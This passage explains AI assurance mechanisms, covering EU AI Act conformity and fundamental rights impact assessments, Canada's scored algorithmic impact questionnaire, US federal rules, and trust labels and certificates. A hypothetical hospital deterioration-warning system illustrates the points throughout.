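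The most useful safeguard is probably the requirement that a notified body inform the other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws a certificate. This makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system elsewhere without the next assessor knowing, though a provider that expects a refusal might still withdraw its application first. A hospital cannot tell from any of these rules whether one notified body is stricter than another. Somebody would have to compare how the systems each body approved performed after approval.

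A deeper objection is that the procedure comes from product safety. It suits a kettle, which is finished when it leaves the factory and performs much the same way in every kitchen. But how well the warning software works depends on how often nurses take measurements, how sick the patients are and whether anyone has time to respond. Article 9 limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This excludes a shortage of night nurses, which could make accurate alerts useless.

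The Act adapts the product model. It defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use", and it requires providers to consider the training and knowledge they can expect of users. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. Some must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These duties cover much of what the provider cannot control, but the CE marking records only the provider's part. The marking therefore does not prove that the software will work on a particular hospital's wards, because the provider could not have established that.

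### When does an update create a new system?

Software changes much more often than most products, so an assessment of the version released in January may not be accurate for the version running in December. The Act therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

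A change of purpose is usually easier to judge than an update to the model. If the provider of the warning software starts selling it for use in patients' homes, the software needs a new assessment. Suppose the provider instead retrains the software on newer records, and the share of deteriorating patients it flags rises from 72% to 76% overall but falls from 70% to 58% among patients over 80, who are especially likely to deteriorate. Whether the update affects compliance depends on whether 58% is still "appropriate", which the Act does not define.

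Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself. A series of small updates, none of them substantial alone, could leave a school or hospital with a system very different from the one that passed.

Providers can avoid some repeat assessments by planning changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment and technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A plan for the warning software might allow yearly retraining as long as the software still flags at least 70% of deteriorating patients overall and 65% in every age group. The update in the example would fail that test because it flags too few older patients. A vague plan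 to "improve performance with new data" would give much less protection. A notified body might reject such a plan, but under internal control nobody outside the company would necessarily read it.

A deployer can also trigger a new assessment. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, and the original provider must then give it the documentation and technical access it needs. Lowering the alert threshold within the range the instructions allow would probably not count as a substantial modification. Retraining the model on the hospital's own records to suit its patients might count, and the hospital would then be responsible for the entire assessment.

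The rule also does not cover changes in the software's surroundings, such as a new laboratory machine that reports slightly different values. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Because the system itself has not changed, the shift does not count as a substantial modification, and detecting it is left to monitoring.

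### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. The provider writes a monitoring plan before release, includes it in the technical documentation, and then collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies.

Much of the relevant data belongs to deployers. The software's logs can show when it raised an alert, but a patient who deteriorated without one may appear only in the hospital's records. Deployers must monitor the system according to the instructions, inform the provider "where relevant", and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the instructions do not require the hospital to count the patients whom the software missed, the provider may receive plenty of data about alerts but very little about these missed patients, who represent the software's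 most dangerous mistakes.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider immediately. The provider must report it to the national authority once it has established a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

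For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. A death after a missed alert would normally be reported through that system.

Incident reports work best for failures that somebody can see. Suppose the new laboratory machine causes the software to flag 60% of deteriorating patients instead of 72%. In a hospital where 200 patients deteriorate each year, the software would miss about 24 more of them. Staff might see each case as a sick patient getting worse, without connecting it to the software, and file no report. To find the pattern, the hospital would have to record every deterioration, including those without an alert, and compare the share flagged with the accuracy stated in the instructions.

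## What does an impact assessment examine?

An impact assessment starts from details of where a system will be used, such as how many nurses work nights at the hospital that buys it, so the deployer usually carries it out. A software company can complete a conformity assessment of its product without knowing these details.

Impact assessment is much older than AI. Many governments require developers to study the likely effects of a dam or motorway before building it, and EU data protection law requires a similar study before an organisation processes personal data in ways that put people at high risk. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* compares Canada's tool for assessing automated decisions to assessments in environmental policy, privacy law and human rights. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026)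 traces human rights impact assessment from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the AI Act.

To assess the software that warns nurses of patient deterioration, the hospital would first describe how it will be used, including which wards will have it and what nurses will do when an alert arrives. It would then list the people affected, including patients whose low scores trigger no alert. Next it would estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. If 200 patients deteriorate in a year and the software flags 72% of them in time, it will miss 56. How many of the 56 come to harm depends on whether nurses keep up their own checks, so as a safeguard the hospital might have nurses make their usual rounds whatever the score. Someone would then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the hospital would publish the assessment so that outsiders can challenge it.

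Two general, non-binding methods follow roughly these steps. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on people and society and how to document the results. HUDERIA, which a committee of the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users consult the people affected and estimate each harm's probability, scale, scope and reversibility. Neither method has a pass mark. Canada, the EU and the United States require some organisations to carry out impact assessments, and the required assessments differ a good deal.

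### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before an automated decision system goes into production. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the paper that proposed the tool, cited a 2018 poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who can get government support such as employment insurance.

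The assessment is an online questionnaire, and the answers add up to a score. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
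| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score equals the raw impact score. If it is 80% or more (at least 62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, and Level III (high) up to 75%. Level IV (very high) is anything above 75%.

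Suppose a department wants software to help decide who receives a housing benefit. The software scores 90 for risk and 60 for mitigation. The team then adds an audit trail and a clearer appeal process, which together earn two more points.

| | First attempt | After two more mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 90 | 90 |
| Mitigation score | 60 (78%) | 62 (81%) |
| Deduction | None | 13.5 |
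| Final score | 90 (53%) | 76.5 (45%) |
| Impact level | III | II |

The two points matter because the deduction is all or nothing. It can move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, although the possible harm to applicants may have changed very little. The level determines which requirements apply, including the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in the decisions. After the level is set, carrying out the required measures does not lower it, and only a new assessment can.

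Answers about risk can have the same effect. Without any deduction, the housing software would drop to Level II if its raw score fell by six points, and a risk question is worth 2.6 points on average. Departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it means that a department that has never checked whether its software could harm disabled applicants may get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

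The level also depends more on what is at stake than on how well the software works. Software that decides asylum claims could reach Level IV even if it is very accurate, while carelessly built software that sorts postal enquiries could stay at Level I. A low level is therefore poor evidence of reliability. Testing and monitoring are separate duties that apply at every level.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* record a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload. The system was at Level I, so the level-specific rules required neither peer review nor notice to clients. Its mitigation score would be far below the 62 points that now earn a deduction, but its raw score was so low that the department didn't need one.

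Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, to check that their answers match the system they built. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has changed the criteria and the scoring algorithm, so comparing scores from different years is risky.

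### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. This requirement applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system for any purpose listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

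This leaves out many high-risk uses. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI has no duty under Article 27. A hospital, even a public one, also has no such duty for the warning software if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

A public benefits office with software that judges who qualifies for housing benefit would be covered. Its assessment must contain six things:

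| Required content | For the benefits office |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system in its own processes | The software recommends a decision, and a caseworker confirms or changes it |
| For how long and how often | Every working day for three years |
| Which groups of people the use is likely to affect | Applicants and their children, especially those with irregular incomes |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A wrong refusal leaves a family unable to pay the rent |
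| How human oversight will work | Caseworkers have time to read the file before they confirm a refusal |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | The office makes an emergency payment while it reviews a complaint |

The deployer must consider the provider's information when identifying the risks, but Article 27 does not require it to test the system on its own applicants. The office could describe all six items carefully and still not know how often the software wrongly refuses people in its town.

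Article 27 also does not prescribe a scale for likelihood or severity. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that uses four levels of each for every right affected, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. This prevents good answers about data from offsetting a serious threat to somebody's income, as they can in a total like Canada's. However, the method is advice rather than official guidance, and someone still has to choose between the levels.

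Many of these deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The original Article 27 said that the new assessment should complement the older one. Osborne Clarke explains that the amended text lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. This should save the benefits office from describing the same software twice. The office would still have to add any harms that the data protection assessment missed, such as those caused by a caseworker approving every refusal without reading the file. In Catalonia, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both assessments in one 64-page form. The region's data protection authority has also released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact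 on fundamental rights*).

The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, but they do not have to wait for approval.

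The duty applies from 2 December 2027. After that, a deployer must update the information if it considers something has changed. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This would save work, but a provider's assessment could again overlook local conditions that the provider does not know.

### What US agencies must do

The White House memorandum M-25-21 combines an impact assessment with testing. Before a federal agency uses high-impact AI, it must run tests that reflect expected real-world results and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. FAS's *Emerging Technology* notes that the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, also required risk assessments and had a waiver process.

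A Veterans Affairs hospital that wanted the warning software would have to begin its impact assessment by stating the software's intended purpose and its expected benefit compared with how the hospital works now, a comparison much like NIST's human baseline. The hospital would also describe the data behind the software and say whether they suit its purpose. It would then consider how using the software, or not using it, would affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It would also include the costs and a schedule for repeating the assessment.

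The agency's independent reviewer must then identify any gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who will accept the risk, and who must sign. The signature makes it harder for anyone to shift responsibility for the decision later. The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy, so the decision depends on the official's judgement.

After deployment, agencies must also monitor performance, train the staff who use the system and, where appropriate, give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact AI function that does not comply.

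An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if a written assessment finds that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must confirm each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and the agency must generally publish a summary with the reasons. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, although the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum does not define how small or short a pilot must be. A pilot can be a sensible way to learn how nurses respond to alerts, but it can also expose patients to the software before anyone has finished the assessment.

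Of the three schemes, the American one comes closest to assessing whether a system will work, because it requires both a test and a comparison with existing practice. Whether agencies do this well depends on how they have complied with the requirements.

### Would another assessor reach the same result?

If two careful teams assess the same system and reach different conclusions, at least one of the assessments is a poor guide to what will happen. Studies of related tasks suggest that how likely assessors are to disagree depends heavily on what they have to judge.

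Most impact assessments depend on estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is, but agreement is poor when people simply estimate either one. In the user study for *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers think about the harms of AI applications, seven raters judged 895 harms, with three raters for each. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

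Detailed criteria help assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to grade security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 18 of 30 cases and were within one grade of each other in 29. Many of their disagreements were about controls that the documents described but that nothing in the system visibly enforced. An assessor of the warning software would face the same difficulty with a hospital policy that nurses must keep up their rounds. One assessor might give credit for the policy, while another might want to see the ward's records.

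Agreement was higher still in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents. Eight raters practised on two examples, then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. The band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). The raters did not choose the band themselves, which probably helped. Canada's approach is similar, so this result suggests that two departments would often agree on questions such as whether software uses personal information. They might agree much less on the 20 questions about impact.

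No rubric can remove disagreements about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health and agreed poorly. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and they did so systematically, because they held different views about what AI should do for people in distress. Averaging such ratings would produce a score that none of the experts believed in. A written record of the disagreement would be more useful to whoever has to decide.

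High agreement would still not prove that an assessment was right. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five annotators rated each benefit, risk and mitigation from 15 workshops, and their rankings agreed fairly well (0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1). The annotators, frequent AI users with legal or AI engineering jobs, judged qualities such as whether an impact was plausible or novel. Nobody checked whether the impacts later occurred. To measure predictive validity, researchers would have to compare the harms assessors listed with those that occurred.

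### Do assessments change or stop projects?

It is difficult to tell from public records how effective impact assessments are. Canadian departments must publish the final assessment of a system that is about to go into production. If a team abandons a project after the first assessment, it has no final result to publish. If the first assessment leads the team to add safeguards, readers see the improved system but not the original plan. The process could look useless or very effective, depending on what readers assume about the missing assessments. Publishing the first version as well, with a note for each abandoned project, would largely solve this.

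Governments also assess how draft laws affect human rights, but the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that national assessments rarely cover the full range of rights and tend to focus on areas such as equality, gender or data protection. The European Commission's assessments of its own proposals were sometimes superficial or missing. An AI assessment that only repeats an existing data protection form could be just as narrow.

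### When the author wants the system approved

The people who complete an impact assessment usually work for the organisation that wants the system, and often on the team developing it. They can understate a risk without lying by choosing the milder of two defensible answers. Canada's scheme makes this fairly easy. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, the online questionnaire displays a running score, and people can use it as many times as they need. This helps a team see early which safeguards it lacks, but also which answers would put the system below Level III.

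The team is worth involving anyway because it knows how the office works and can still change the design. An outsider who arrives a week before launch may be able to do little more than object. Involving the team still leaves open whether anything corrects for its interest in the result.

Publication is one way to correct a department's answers. If a department claims that applicants can easily appeal, a welfare charity can read the claim and say that they cannot. However, the charity may not see the evidence behind the answers, and it may see the answers too late to influence the design. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges. Less is published elsewhere. US agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but M-25-21 does not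 require them to publish the assessments. In the EU, Article 27 only requires deployers to notify the authority, although under the 2024 Act public authorities also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database. A rejected borrower might therefore not be able to read the bank's assessment.

Outside review deals with the conflict of interest more directly, but in Canada the type of peer review depends on the impact level, which depends on the department's own answers. A team that understates the risks may therefore get a lighter review. The US rule is better in this respect because every high-impact use needs an independent reviewer unless the agency obtains a waiver. The reviewer still works for the same agency as the team, and the official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections. Article 27 does not require a reviewer.

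The people affected have no reason to want a bad system approved, and they often know things the team does not. Applicants could tell the benefits office that the income records its software relies on are incomplete because many of them are paid in cash. Yet consultation carries little weight in these schemes. In Canada it is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can reach the 62 it needs for the deduction without earning any for consultation. A recital in the EU's 2024 Act suggests that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but leaves the choice to the deployers (SpringLex, 2024). US agencies must offer the public a way to give feedback, but only where appropriate.

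The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have written a guide to help deployers treat the EU assessment as more than a formality, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*. But consultation alone will not reveal an error rate. To find it, the benefits office needs a reviewer who can demand the test results and applicants who can explain which cases the test left out.

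## What do trust ratings, labels and certificates measure?

An impact assessment can run to dozens of pages, and few of the people who buy or use a system will read it. A trust rating is much quicker to read, but people who see only the result can't tell what the assessors looked at. One company may earn a certificate for its management practices and another a high grade for its chatbot's answers to test questions, and a hospital manager could take both to mean that the products are safe.

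### What the assessors look at

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation, and the standard sets requirements for how that organisation manages the AI it provides or uses, according to IEC's (2023) summary. An auditor visiting the company behind the software that warns nurses of patient deterioration would check who approves new versions, how staff record risks and what happens after a complaint. The auditor would not be expected to count the patients whose deterioration the software misses.

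The company pays a certification body for the audit. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a recertification audit at the end, according to the page *ISO/IEC 42001* by SQS, a Swiss certifier. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). The final draft has clauses on suspending a certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope, and it bases the length of an audit partly on how many people work on AI (ISO, 2025).

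A certificate may cover only part of a company, so a hospital should check that it covers the part that makes the product the hospital wants. Amazon's cloud business, for example, named four services when it announced its certification in November 2024, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. The hospital should also not treat the certificate as proof of legal compliance. DQS, which sells the certificates, says in *ISO 42001 explained* that ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself bring compliance with the AI Act. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in May 2026, but the management-system standard cited in support of the Act is EN 18286.

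Other schemes label a product or service. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, the Digital Trust Label, which comes from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. The provider asks for an audit, and outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then double-checks their report. The provider must fix any faults before it gets the label, which lasts three years with two further audits. The paper's example of a reliability criterion is that the provider must do what is needed to keep the service running. Warning software that never went offline could meet that criterion even if it missed half the patients it should flag.

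VDE SPEC 90012, which the German engineering association VDE published in 2022, grades an AI product separately on values such as transparency, fairness and reliability. The grades run from A to G, like those on a refrigerator's energy label. To reach them, it breaks each value down into criteria, then into indicators, and then into things an assessor can observe. It sets no minimum grade, so the buyer decides which grades are good enough.

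In tests of model behaviour, assessors judge the model's answers rather than the company behind it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret from developers. Other AI models judge the replies, and the share of unsafe replies determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024. Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a set of reference models, so "Good" means roughly that it was typical of models at the time.

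The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers first published in 2023, measures only what companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. It has 100 indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. A company can earn a point for publishing the results of a risk test even if they are bad.

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that advises families and schools, has reviewers test AI products and rate their risk to children and teenagers. A chatbot that is acceptable for adults could get a poor rating if, for example, it encourages a lonely 13-year-old to treat it as a friend.

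| Scheme | What assessors inspect | Who commissions it | How a provider can lose its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's management of AI | The organisation, which pays the certifier | The certifier suspends or withdraws it, or it expires after three years |
| Digital Trust Label | A digital service | The provider | It expires after three years, with two audits in between |
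| VDE SPEC 90012 | A product, one value at a time | Usually the provider | A new assessment gives lower grades |
| AILuminate | A model's replies to test prompts | MLCommons, whose members include AI developers | A new version of the model does worse |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What a company publishes | University researchers | The next edition gives a lower score |
| Common Sense Media's ratings | A product's risks to young users | The non-profit | Reviewers revise the rating |

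Who commissions an assessment affects what the assessors can see. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, warn that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders often lack the access to find out. An auditor whom the company pays can read internal records and interview staff, but has a financial interest in keeping the company as a client. A university team or non-profit that starts its own review does not have that conflict, but it may see little more than any customer does.

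### How many judgements become one score

Anyone producing a single score has to choose what to measure, put the measurements on a common scale and combine them. Each step involves a judgement that can change which product ranks first.

An assessor first has to choose a scale, and the same evidence can produce different scores depending on that choice. Suppose the warning software flags 72% of deteriorating patients in time. An assessor who uses the percentage as the score gives it 72. Another might consider 50% worthless and 90% the best anyone can expect, and so score 50% as 0 and 90% as 100. On that scale, 72% is 22 points into a 40-point range, so the software scores 55.

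The next choice is how to combine the scores. Here are two systems, with weights of 50% for accuracy, 30% for fairness and 20% for security:

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Security | Weighted average | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 85 | 40 | 78.5 | 40 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 69 | 65 |

System A's average is 45 + 25.5 + 8, or 78.5, well ahead of System B's. If only the weakest score counts, System B leads by 25 points. Either ranking can arise without any manipulation. Changing the weights could also reverse the result, but the change would have to be large. If accuracy and fairness keep the same weights relative to each other, System B has the higher average only when security gets more than about 42% of the total weight.

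An average suits qualities that can make up for one another. For example, a slightly less accurate system might be worth having if it is much fairer. But accurate risk scores don't help a ward if intruders can change them. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics supports the second rule in cases like that.

The weakest-score rule also has problems. A system scoring 95, 95 and 64 would lose to System B by one point, which could easily be measurement error. The rule also gives System A's provider no credit for improving anything except security. One compromise is to set a minimum for each quality and average each passing system's scores. System A is excluded if the security minimum is 50 but wins if it is 35, so the ranking depends on who sets the minimum.

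The Digital Trust Label is closer to the weakest-score rule, since the provider has to correct each fault the auditors find. Partial credit is the opposite approach. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point to LEED, the green-building rating, in which a building can earn one of four levels without a perfect result on any criterion. They suggest that an AI system with excellent safety and transparency could likewise get an entry-level certificate before there is long-term evidence of its results. This would encourage providers to start, but it would also certify systems whose long-term performance nobody has shown.

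A hospital can avoid most of these problems by asking for the separate scores and setting its own minimum for each. The single score is most dangerous for people who never see the separate scores, such as patients and job applicants.

### What labels do to the people who see them

Several experiments have examined whether labels work, but "work" in these studies means that people trust the system more or want to use it.

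In an early study, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and then surveyed 302. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes scenario, such as a loan decision, and one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, read about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same AI again, knowing it had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without a label, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected.

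The interviews show that people can find a label reassuring without knowing what it certifies. Eleven of the 12 participants thought the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and one wanted to know whether the AI was right 99% of the time or 80%.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, dealt with the missing comparison group by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, on invented systems such as MyJob, which screens job applications. The label raised trust and the intention to use the system in all three. In the second experiment, a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

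In the second experiment, which recruited participants through social media and direct messages, the detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, whose sample was meant to represent the UK population, the same label raised it by about 0.8 points, which is probably the better estimate. The stakes made no difference to the label's effect in the third experiment, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

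In the third experiment, a label on one system also lowered ratings of a competitor. Participants who had just seen a labelled system rated the competence of a second, openly unlabelled system at 3.9 out of 7, while those who had not rated it at 4.2. Those who had seen the labelled system were also less willing to use the unlabelled one. If a small company cannot afford certification, buyers may rate its product lower because a rival has a label, even if the two products work equally well.

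MyJob is fictional, so its accuracy could not have influenced participants. They still agreed more strongly that it was competent when it came with a label. This is the clearest sign that such experiments measure trust rather than reliability.

Other evidence suggests the effect is less dependable. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A label from a national nursing association might therefore increase trust in the warning software much more than one from an unknown foundation. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least.

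OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an academic experiment, describes how 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, participants trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used the system, its reliability had the strongest influence on trust and vigilance, and certification no longer directly affected trust.

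Certification affected trust indirectly. Participants were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and that disappointment lowered their trust. This does not show that failing certified systems always end up less trusted. Certification also had a benefit, because it made participants with an unreliable system more likely to follow its correct advice.

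On a ward, the initial drop in vigilance may matter more than the later disappointment. Nurses using certified software might check patients with low scores less often in the first weeks, before anyone knows which patients the software misses. Nurses who later lose trust in it might dismiss correct alerts.

### How much a badge tells a buyer

Even an accurate label can mean very different things in different markets. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* with 330 people, who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%.

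Some participants saw a badge showing each system's accuracy on a test. All the good systems had high test accuracy, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had learned from poor data and failed on new cases. A badge that correctly reported test accuracy could therefore still mislead people about how well a system would work in use.

The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad. Their settings give the following odds to someone who picks a system with a high-accuracy badge:

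| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with the badge | Good systems among them | Chance that a badged system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Choosing a badged system therefore makes sense in the first two markets but is a mistake in the third, even though the badge relies on the same test in each. To interpret a label, a buyer needs to know how many bad products carry it. That depends on how many bad products there were to begin with and how many the assessors let through.

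The badges helped participants avoid many of the bad systems and make better decisions. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when nine in ten were bad. The badges mainly helped people choose between systems and did not make them delegate more often overall.

Another 30 participants saw both the accuracy and the quality of the data, which told them exactly which system was good. Even with this perfect information, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

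### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on what a system does for people once it is in use. Their paper, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they offer a middling price for all of them, owners of good cars stop selling, and the average car on sale gets worse. The paper applies this to AI, arguing that a company that pays for safety teams and audits cannot charge more for doing so, because buyers hear much the same claims from every company.

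The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper argues that simply asking companies to disclose more would not solve this, because an honest company gives its critics a list of its weaknesses while a silent competitor suffers no penalty.

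One paper compared ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the Digital Trust Label, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The paper proposes tiered certificates, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of good results. Assessors independent of the AI industry would examine the whole system in use, and their findings would be comparable across products.

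The lemons premise is plausible but only partly tested. Erlei and colleagues show that people make worse choices when they cannot see quality and better ones with even a partial signal. However, their experiment used a fixed price and simulated sellers, so it did not test whether good providers leave the market. A hospital that can run the warning software silently for three months also depends less on labels than a consumer picking an app, because it has its own test results.

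The bigger difficulty is collecting enough data. A provider needs about 310 deteriorating patients to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share that its software flags. A hospital with 200 such patients a year would need roughly a year and a half to supply that data. To show a benefit, the provider has to compare patients with and without the software. Suppose 4% of patients on these wards die and the provider believes that its alerts reduce this to 3.5%. A trial with the customary 80% chance of detecting that difference would need around 23,000 patients in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards rather than individual patients. The provider might be selling a different version of the software by the time the trial finished.

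The paper answers that leading AI companies already have much of the evidence, such as red-team results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that certifiers would mainly standardise and verify it. That is a fair answer for the lowest tier, but most of this material shows how a company tests its systems and what went wrong, which is the kind of evidence the paper finds insufficient. For the higher tiers, someone would still have to pay for trials like the one above, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one with better software.

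A cheaper version might keep most of the value. Certifiers could require providers to publish error rates from several deployments and update them every year, and could allow claims of benefit only for products backed by a proper comparison. Later buyers could then see how the software had performed elsewhere, though the first hospital to buy it would still have no results.

One of the paper's authors has a stake in certification through an affiliation with the Digital Trust Council, which could gain influence if the idea spread. The authors also chose the criteria for scoring the ten instruments, including how well each one sends a signal to the market. Guidance such as the NIST framework was never meant to do that, so its low mark is weak evidence of poor quality. In the paper's favour, it endorses no particular scheme, asks for safeguards against industry influence on certifiers and admits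 that certification may change little if buyers care more about price.

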